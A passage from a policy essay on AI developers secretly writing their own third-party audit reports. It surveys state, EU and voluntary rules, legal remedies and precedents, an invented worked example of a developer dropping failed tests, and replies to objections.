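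### The penalty in Illinois

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly did not list ghostwriting as a violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that it amounts to a listed one, such as failing to have an independent audit or making a materially false or misleading statement about the developer's compliance with its framework. A developer can defend itself against the second charge by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith, but this would be difficult for a company that had secretly written its own audit report.

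For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The largest developers would hardly notice it. Bad publicity might hurt them more, especially if customers had relied on the audit.

The penalties apply only to the developer. An auditor who knowingly signed the developer's text would face no penalty under the act, though other laws or a professional body might impose one. The act also doesn't require the developer to withdraw a tainted report or pay for a new audit. The next annual audit might replace that report, but readers could be relying on it in the meantime.

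### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits on 9 September 2026. According to a news report by Richard Ramos, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. The governor's office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. Illinois had required audits two months earlier, but California went further in regulating the auditors.

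It did this mainly through the second law, AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the legislature's official summary. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers without first registering with a state agency. Auditors must put their registration numbers on their advertising.

A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while helping to audit it. It must also refuse the work if it has any financial, business, employment or other interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The second requirement is broader than the Illinois rule and might exclude an auditor that depends on one developer for most of its business.

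An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. These periods do not appear in the summary of the final law. An auditor could perhaps sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer a week later, unless the general ban on conflicting interests prevented it.

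The auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The summary does not include a duty to disclose the company's contributions to the text. But if the company had secretly written the report, an auditor who signed that statement would struggle to show the independence, objectivity and integrity that the law requires.

If an auditor commits a breach, the agency can remove it from the register, which bars it from selling these audits in California, and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and an auditor may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

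If the same audit fell under both states' laws, Illinois could fine the developer that wrote the report, and California could put the auditor who signed it out of business. Illinois protects some of the developer's employees who might reveal the arrangement, and California protects the auditor's employees.

### European audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the closest law already in operation. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

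The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These fixed periods are easier to enforce than a general ban on conflicts of interest, because an investigator only needs to check contracts and dates.

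The auditing organisation draws up the report. It must include a declaration of interests, the methods, the main findings, a list of outside parties consulted and an overall opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the platform has a month to adopt a separate report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

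This separate report is a good idea that the AI laws could copy. A company that thinks the auditor has misunderstood something can explain why under its own name, so it has less excuse to ask the auditor to soften the text. Readers can see both views and who holds them.

Article 37 also forbids platforms from hampering, undermining or unduly influencing the audit. A platform that secretly wrote the auditor's findings would almost certainly break this rule, but one that corrected a wrong date wouldn't. It is less clear whether comments on emphasis and tone, like those OpenAI made on the Hugging Face investigation, count as undue influence. The article doesn't require the auditor to list the platform's comments on a draft, so readers might never be able to judge whether the influence was undue.

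The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act. For a company with turnover of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $30 million, thirty times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also demand information from the auditor and fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. This power would help in a ghostwriting case, since the auditor's emails and drafts should show who wrote what.

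### Europe's code for AI developers

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign an EU code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, and companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and can't find a suitable evaluator.

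Under the code, an outside evaluator that produces a report writes it itself. When the developer reports to the EU's AI Office, it must include any such reports that are available, as far as confidentiality permits, and let the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. A contract that lets the developer veto bad findings seems hard to reconcile with this. But the code doesn't specifically prohibit a developer from suggesting or drafting text, or require this to be disclosed.

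The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. Breaking the code isn't automatically a breach of the act, because a developer may comply with the act in another way. The Commission would therefore have to show that the ghostwritten evaluation caused the developer to fail in its legal duty to assess and reduce risks. That may be difficult if the developer also did thorough tests of its own.

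### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that includes an external auditor. It also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that wrote its own auditor's report would risk embarrassment, but no penalty under the accord. Signing it would also probably not excuse a developer from Illinois's rules. The state can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if that law or document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

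### Standards that address the writing

The clearest rule on authorship comes from AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and bases its own rules on it, including the rule that the evaluator controls the write-up, which prevents a developer from secretly writing it. Developers may not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator's work, and the evaluator discloses possible conflicts of interest.

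SecureBio's account mentions no consequence for an evaluator that breaks these rules. The Forum's members could presumably expel a fellow member, but an evaluator that wanted to please developers could simply not adopt the standard.

A government institute in Canada gives similar but vaguer advice, which is not binding. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and any potential conflicts of interest in "the production and reporting" of results. A developer that drafts the findings has such a conflict, but an evaluator could comply by writing that the developer had given it free access to the model, without mentioning the drafting.

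The Canadian post is part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies that includes the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Best Practice* is a technical guide to automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers. It doesn't cover who writes the report or how the developer may be involved. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, where a developer's drafting could do the most damage.

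Still, some of its technical advice would help expose a ghostwritten evaluation. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the questions and answers, along with the versions of the model and the test code. An evaluator that had only signed the developer's text would struggle to produce these. If the evaluator had run the tests, though, one couldn't tell from the logs who wrote the conclusions.

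The guide also describes preregistration as good practice, meaning that evaluators plan their experiments and draft a report of the results before they start working with the model. This makes it harder to choose only the convenient results later, provided the draft leaves the results blank. A draft with the results already filled in would repeat what DeepDelver accused Delve of doing. The guide doesn't specify who approves the draft, so an evaluator could follow it and still give the developer a say in the draft.

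### Proposals from researchers

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of background information for evaluation reports. The list covers the auditor's identity, the scope and methods, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process and any independent review. The information on integrity includes how the developer or other client chose the auditor and who paid. A report that claimed a sound process would be misleading if the developer had secretly drafted it.

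They also scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, for how much of this information they contained. Each item could get 0, 1 or 2 points. Reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated but only 0.15 for integrity, the lowest score of any item. Three reports got one point for integrity, and all three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two on Google's Gemini. The other 17 got zero, including every report by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute.

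These scores measure only what a report disclosed, so a zero does not suggest that a developer had interfered. They show that readers of these early reports could learn a lot about the tests but almost nothing about the evaluator's relationship with the developer. METR has since published much more about its terms. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 sets of rules and policies on AI and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

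*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Companies could correct factual errors through a structured process but could not exert "undue influence on conclusions". In effect, they could review a report for accuracy but would have no right to approve it. Several of its authors work for METR, AVERI and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have experience of audits and an interest in the demand for them.

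The proposal also has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. They range from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all developers of advanced models and the second for the leading ones. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

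Higher levels protect an auditor from a company that hides evidence. In a ghostwriting case, though, the auditor usually knows about the company's drafting and the reader doesn't. A report could claim a high level even if the company had written the conclusions. The paper that proposes these levels also proposes a non-profit body to oversee auditors, which would help more here. It would be modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If auditors had to hand over their files, the body could compare them with the published reports. No such body exists yet for AI audits.

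### Where the rules leave gaps

The rule that most clearly gives the evaluator control of the writing has no stated penalty, and the laws that do have penalties do not expressly mention ghostwriting. A prosecutor or regulator would have to infer from words such as "independent", "produce" or "unduly" that ghostwriting is unlawful. That inference is easy when a developer wrote the whole report and the auditor only signed it, but much less certain when the developer drafted two paragraphs of findings and the auditor agreed with them.

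| Law, standard or proposal | Who writes the report | Secret drafting by the developer | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it | Evaluator controls the write-up | Barred in substance | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Auditing organisation | Implied to be wrong by the ban on undue influence | Fine of up to 6% of the platform's turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | Third party must "produce" it | Implied to be wrong by the duty to have an independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, for the developer only |
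| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor provides and signs it | Implied to be wrong by the auditor's duties of independence and integrity | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluator, if it produces a report | Implied to be wrong by the evaluator's control over publication | None in the code, but fines are possible under the AI Act |
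| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Auditor | Implied to be wrong by the limit on companies' influence | Loss of accreditation, if a body with that power is created |
| Audit Cards | Evaluator or developer | Implied to be wrong by the call to report on the integrity of the process | None, as a voluntary template |
| Canadian guidance | Any evaluator | Implied to be wrong by the advice to disclose conflicts | None |
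| International network's technical guide | Not covered | Not covered | None |

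## Whether courts' remedies should apply to an AI audit written by the developer

Few rules on AI audits specify what should happen if the developer secretly writes the report. Courts' remedies for similar conduct would mostly suit AI audits, but they would need to be adapted because these audits usually have no judge or opposing party. No AI law or standard yet combines these remedies, so the case for each depends mainly on comparison with other fields.

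### Accuracy review and authorship

The remedies should apply only when a developer secretly writes findings or conclusions. For example, they should apply if a developer reviewing a draft for accuracy sends back a new paragraph arguing that the model's failures were minor, and the auditor pastes it in without disclosing who wrote it. They should not apply if the developer only points out that the draft names the wrong version of the model.

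A correction that turns a fail into a pass can be legitimate if the auditor decides whether to make it and tells readers about it. For example, the developer might show that the test software crashed and recorded some of the model's refusals as failures. The auditor should then check the logs, decide whether to drop those tests, and disclose the decision in the report.

It would help if developers commented only in writing, gave evidence for each error they identified, and left any rewriting to the auditor. A developer that dislikes the report's tone could publish a reply under its own name, as online platforms in Europe do after an unfavorable audit.

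### What each remedy would mean without a trial

Nobody can stop people from reading a published AI audit, so exclusion would have to take another form. A state agency could refuse to count a ghostwritten report towards the developer's legal duty to have an audit, which would leave the developer with no valid audit for that year. The report should stay public but be relabeled as the developer's own assessment.

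Relabelling is better than deletion because self-assessments are useful. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that developers have better access to the relevant material and that outsiders often start from what developers have written. It also thought self-assessments were unlikely to be enough, since companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. A reader who knows that the developer wrote the report can allow for this.

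If the developer secretly wrote one chapter out of ten, labeling that chapter as the developer's may be enough, provided the auditor can show from its notes and test logs that the other nine are its own work. If those records are missing, the whole report should lose its status as an independent audit. Otherwise an auditor could preserve that status for a ghostwritten report by destroying the records.

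The next remedy is to review decisions that relied on the report. Courts are reluctant to set aside judgments, partly because lawsuits have to end at some point. Decisions about AI models are usually easier to revisit. For example, a hospital that pays for access to a model can stop using it next month. Anyone who relied on a ghostwritten audit should therefore revisit their decision, and change it if an honest report might have led to a different one. The developer should have to notify them in the same place it published the audit.

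Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They were thinking mainly of changes to the AI system, but anyone relying on an audit also assumes that the auditor reached its own conclusions, so the same mechanism could cover ghostwriting.

Some decisions can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and run the model without permission, and discovering a month later that the audit was ghostwritten won't undo that. A regulator would do better to check who wrote the audit before such a release.

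A new audit should usually follow, at the developer's expense. The developer shouldn't choose the new auditor, or it could repeat the arrangement with a different firm. An agency could choose the auditor and hold the money until the work is finished. The new auditor should plan its tests and reach provisional conclusions before reading the old report, because the experts who were supposed to replace Cabrera's work in Ecuador ended up relying on it. The auditor should test the model people use now, and also the version originally audited if anyone still uses it.

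Of the courts' remedies, disclosure of drafts needs the most adjustment. A draft audit might describe how to get past a model's safeguards, so publishing every version would be reckless. Brundage and colleagues propose a redacted report for the public and a full one for company boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Under a similar arrangement for drafts, the auditor could keep every version, every comment from the developer and the complete test logs, and show them to the regulator on request. The public would get a short list of the changes the developer requested and how the auditor responded to each. The auditor's internal discussions could normally stay private, since they aren't evidence of the developer's influence.

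The last remedy is a penalty, and both the developer and the auditor should face one, because either could have prevented the ghostwriting by refusing to take part. The developer usually has more to gain, so its fine should take away what it gained from the favourable report. The auditor makes a false statement by signing the report, so it should return its fee and, if it knew what it was signing, lose its licence or accreditation.

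Auditors who fear being sued might stop judging how serious a problem is, which is often what readers most need. NTIA cites a commenter who thought that AI audits should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no answer if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. But a penalty for ghostwriting would punish auditors for misrepresenting who did the work, which they can easily avoid, rather than for judging badly.

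### Existing liability in US consumer law

A developer that advertises a ghostwritten audit as independent may already be violating Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a company can also deceive people by leaving out material information that they need to avoid being misled.

The decided case closest to ghostwriting is *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Roca Labs, Inc* (2018), in which a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida ruled for the FTC without a trial. Roca Labs sold a diet supplement it called a "Gastric Bypass Alternative" and controlled Gastricbypass.me, a website that looked like an independent source of information. According to the FTC, the judge found that the company had deceptively hidden its control of the site and its financial relationship with people who gave testimonials. *Roca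 Labs' Anti-Review Clause Violates FTC Act* (2018), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's view that ownership of the site was material, partly because the site dealt with health.

The judge also found that Roca Labs' weight-loss claims were deceptive, so the case doesn't show how a court would rule if everything on the website were true. But hiding who controlled the site was a separate deception, which supports the view that a developer can mislead customers about who wrote an audit even if the results are accurate.

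A company can also be liable for a false claim of independence that someone else published. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit held LeadClick liable over fake news websites on which a supposed reporter claimed to have independently tested weight-loss products. LeadClick managed the network of advertisers that ran these sites. It didn't create them, but its staff knew about them, approved them and sometimes asked for edits. When one advertiser considered removing the fake reporter's picture, a LeadClick employee advised him to keep it and just add the word "advertorial".

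The court held LeadClick liable because the company knew about the deception, took part in it and had the authority to control the content, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Affirms Ruling Holding Affiliate Marketing Network Liable*. By the same reasoning, an auditor might be liable if it helped a developer write the report and then let the developer advertise it as independent. The comparison isn't exact, since LeadClick's reporters had never tested anything, while an AI auditor may have run real tests.

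An older case shows how a court might limit the remedy. Litton advertised that 76% of "independent" service technicians recommended its microwave ovens, but it had surveyed only technicians at agencies it had authorised to do warranty work. The FTC ordered Litton to stop misrepresenting surveys of any consumer product, and to keep the documents behind future surveys for FTC staff to inspect.

In *Litton Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), the Ninth Circuit let the FTC's order cover other products because Litton could easily use the same trick to sell them. But it removed the part about product tests, since the case had involved only surveys. An order against a developer that ghostwrote one model's audit could therefore probably cover audits of its other models, but might not cover its advertising in general.

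Consumer law has two weaknesses as a remedy for ghostwritten audits. It deals mainly with what companies tell customers, so it may not cover a developer that files a ghostwritten report with a state agency and never mentions it in its marketing. The FTC has also had more trouble recovering money since 2021, when the US Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that it can't get refunds through the kind of lawsuit it had relied on for decades. The FTC can still ask a court to order a company to stop.

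### Existing liability in securities law

Securities law covers false statements to investors, including investors in private companies. Investors who sue for fraud usually have to prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it and that it cost them money. The FTC has an easier task, since it doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone.

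No court has ruled on the main question in the securities cases that most resemble a ghostwritten audit. One of these cases concerns the mining company Vale, whose dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of obtaining eight fraudulent declarations that the dam was stable, using unreliable laboratory data, and hiding information from its safety auditors. K&L Gates' *Vale's ESG Disclosures Lead to Regulatory and Shareholder Litigation* (2022) quotes the allegation that Vale removed auditors "when they refused to bend to Vale's will".

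NYU records show that Vale agreed to a final judgment in April 2023 without admitting or denying the claims it settled. The total cost was $55.9 million. Investors are suing Vale separately, and in March 2026 a judge refused to break up their class action, according to *Vale S.A*, a page by Kaplan Fox, one of the law firms involved.

The closest example from the AI industry involves Evolv, which sells AI-powered scanners meant to detect weapons. In 2022 the security research group IPVM reported that Evolv had pressed an outside tester, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, to edit its report. The tester's results conflicted with Evolv's claims about what the scanner could detect. Kirby McInerney (2024), a law firm that represents investors, repeated the accusation when it announced a lawsuit against the company.

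Evolv reached a $15 million settlement in principle in August 2025, and Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* reports that the investors asked for preliminary approval in April 2026. The lawsuit also accused Evolv of recording revenue improperly, so nobody can tell how much of the money was for the edited report. Evolv was accused of pressing a tester to change the tester's own report, which falls short of writing it.

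The Theranos case led to a verdict, but for wire fraud, a general crime outside securities law. Theranos claimed that its device could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, put drug companies' logos on favourable reports about the device and emailed them to the pharmacy chain Walgreens as "three independent due diligence reports". Walgreens understood that Pfizer had written or approved one of them, but Pfizer and Schering-Plough had neither endorsed the conclusions nor allowed Theranos to use their logos.

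Investors saw the reports too, and it mattered to them that large outside companies seemed to vouch for the technology. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. The case also involved other kinds of false statement, so the verdict doesn't prove that the reports alone would have been enough. Pfizer also never agreed to the use of its name, whereas an auditor who signs a ghostwritten report does, and the developer's lawyers would probably argue that the auditor adopted the report by signing it.

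### A worked example

In an invented case, a developer promises to release a model only if it helps attackers break into computer networks in no more than 1% of tests. An outside auditor runs 1,000 tests. The developer then secretly writes the report, and the auditor signs it. The report gives 4 failures in 940 tests, a rate of 0.43%.

Some months later an employee leaks the developer's draft and the test logs, which show that the developer had dropped 60 tests, 50 of them failures. The full result is 54 failures in 1,000 tests, or 5.4%, well over the limit and nearly 13 times the published rate.

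The missing tests were clearly not a random selection, because 60 tests picked by chance from the 1,000 would have included about three failures. The model could fail only 10 of the 1,000 tests and stay within the limit, and nobody disputes four of the failures. If the developer's defence is that the 60 tests were faulty, at least 44 of the other 50 failures would have to be passes that the software had recorded wrongly. One bug could conceivably have caused that, but the developer would have to prove it from the logs and explain why it didn't tell readers.

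Four organisations had copies of the report:

| Organisation | What it did with the report | Could the true result have changed its decision? |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Accepted it as the developer's compulsory audit | Yes, and the secret authorship alone should have been enough |
| Hospital group | Bought the model under a policy that allowed a failure rate of at most 1% | Yes |
| Insurer | Set the developer's premium before the report arrived | No, because it didn't use the report |
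| City government | Ran its own tests, found a failure rate of about 5% and added an extra filter | Very unlikely |

The purchase records are better evidence of reliance than what anyone remembers later. If the hospital's approval memo quotes 0.43%, the hospital used the report, even if an embarrassed manager now claims to have ignored it. In Ecuador, the number of waste pits similarly revealed the source of the judgment.

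The agency should treat the developer as unaudited for the year and require it to republish the report under its own name, with the full result. The hospital should block the model from its network until it decides whether to keep using it. The insurer and the city don't need to reopen anything, although the insurer might want to ask about the episode at the next renewal.

The new auditor should write fresh tests. Putting the 60 missing ones back wouldn't be enough, because the developer has now seen all 1,000 and could have trained the model to pass them. If the developer has improved the model since the first audit, the new auditor might find a failure rate below 1%. That would be good news for the hospital, but it wouldn't excuse the first report.

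The drafts and emails would help determine the auditor's penalty. Its own staff ran 1,000 tests, so whoever signed a report on 940 either knew that some were missing or didn't check. If the signer knew, the auditor should lose its accreditation. If the signer was only careless, the auditor might keep its accreditation after a suspension, but should still return the fee. The developer's fine should be larger than what it gained by releasing the model on time. If the developer had also advertised the 0.43% figure as an independent result, the FTC could pursue it for both the false number and the false claim of independence.

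Now suppose that the auditor ran only 940 tests, of which four failed, and the developer secretly wrote the report without changing any numbers. The hospital relied only on the failure rate, which was right, so its purchase can stand. A customer who relied on the text might have a stronger complaint if, for example, the report called the four failures "minor" when an independent author might have pointed out that all four exposed patients' records.

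The report should still lose its status as an independent audit, because readers wanted the auditor's judgement and got the developer's. Instead of repeating all 940 tests, a second auditor could check the logs, rerun a sample and write new conclusions, which would cost much less. The drafts should still go to the regulator, since nobody can be sure the numbers are right until someone has compared them with the logs. The penalties should be smaller, but both companies should still face some because they misled readers about who had judged the model. If companies escaped penalties whenever the numbers were correct, developers would have little to lose by ghostwriting every favourable audit.

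### Objections and replies

Developers know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as what data they trained a model on or why they removed a safeguard. This is a good reason for them to supply information, and even to write a description of their own system, as companies do in commercial audits. It doesn't justify hiding who wrote it. An auditor who can't check a developer's claim can say so and attribute the claim to the developer. Readers need to know how much of an audit rests on the company's word, even if the answer disappoints them.

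Security is a more difficult problem, because some test results would help criminals. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and suggest letting part of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But redaction only removes text, so the developer doesn't need to write any. It also shouldn't change the totals. In the invented case, if the 60 tests described real weaknesses in computer networks, the developer could have had good reasons to keep them secret. The report could then have left out the descriptions and still included the fact that the model failed 50 of the tests.

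Exclusion might also discard a true warning. The scientists who want the glyphosate review reinstated similarly argue that nobody should retract a paper without showing that its science is wrong. Relabelling mostly avoids this problem, since people can still read the report. A developer's warning about its own model is more believable than its reassurances, because the developer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. Regulators and customers should therefore be free to use a ghostwritten report against the developer, even after it stops counting as an audit. This would also prevent a developer from getting rid of an unwelcome audit by admitting that it wrote part of it.

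Harsh rules could also make developers less willing to give outsiders access. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack considered this when editing their report. BSA, a software industry group cited by NTIA, argued that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. That argument is persuasive for private self-criticism, but much less so for a report that the company wants the public to trust because an outsider wrote it.

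Penalties could scare developers away from voluntary evaluations, so it seems sensible to treat these evaluations more gently. If a developer secretly wrote a voluntary report, relabelling it and applying the ordinary law on false advertising may be enough. The full penalties would then apply only to audits that the law requires, which a developer can't avoid by refusing access. In both cases, a developer that discloses its part in the drafting from the start should face no penalty beyond the label.

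Evaluators also need some protection. Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) called for legal "safe harbours" that shield outside evaluators from being sued or punished for testing models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would give this protection only to auditors who follow established good practice, which would presumably exclude an auditor who signed a report the developer wrote.

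The hardest objection to answer is that an AI audit has no opposing party. Chevron spent years and a great deal of money exposing the Cabrera report because it stood to lose billions of dollars. Nobody has a comparable reason to investigate an AI audit, and both the developer and the auditor want to hide the developer's authorship. Deb Raji, an AI researcher who spoke at the Stanford workshop, said that auditors have little protection against retaliation, so even an honest employee of the auditor may say nothing.

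Regulators could partly fill the opponent's role by inspecting audit files at random. If they checked one audit in ten, a developer that ghostwrote its audit every year for five years would have about a 41% chance of being inspected at least once. That might worry the auditor, whose business depends on its reputation, but the developer might take the risk. If ghostwriting one audit saved it $20 million, the fine would have to exceed $200 million for ghostwriting to lose money on average, but the highest fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million.

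Rewarding the first party to confess could work better than a larger fine. Competition authorities often reduce or cancel the penalty for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report the others, which gives every member a reason to confess before someone else does. An auditor and a developer that hide the developer's authorship would have a similar incentive if the first to come forward kept its licence or paid a much smaller fine. The reward should go only to a company that hands over the drafts and test logs, because without them the regulator could not tell which findings were the developer's.
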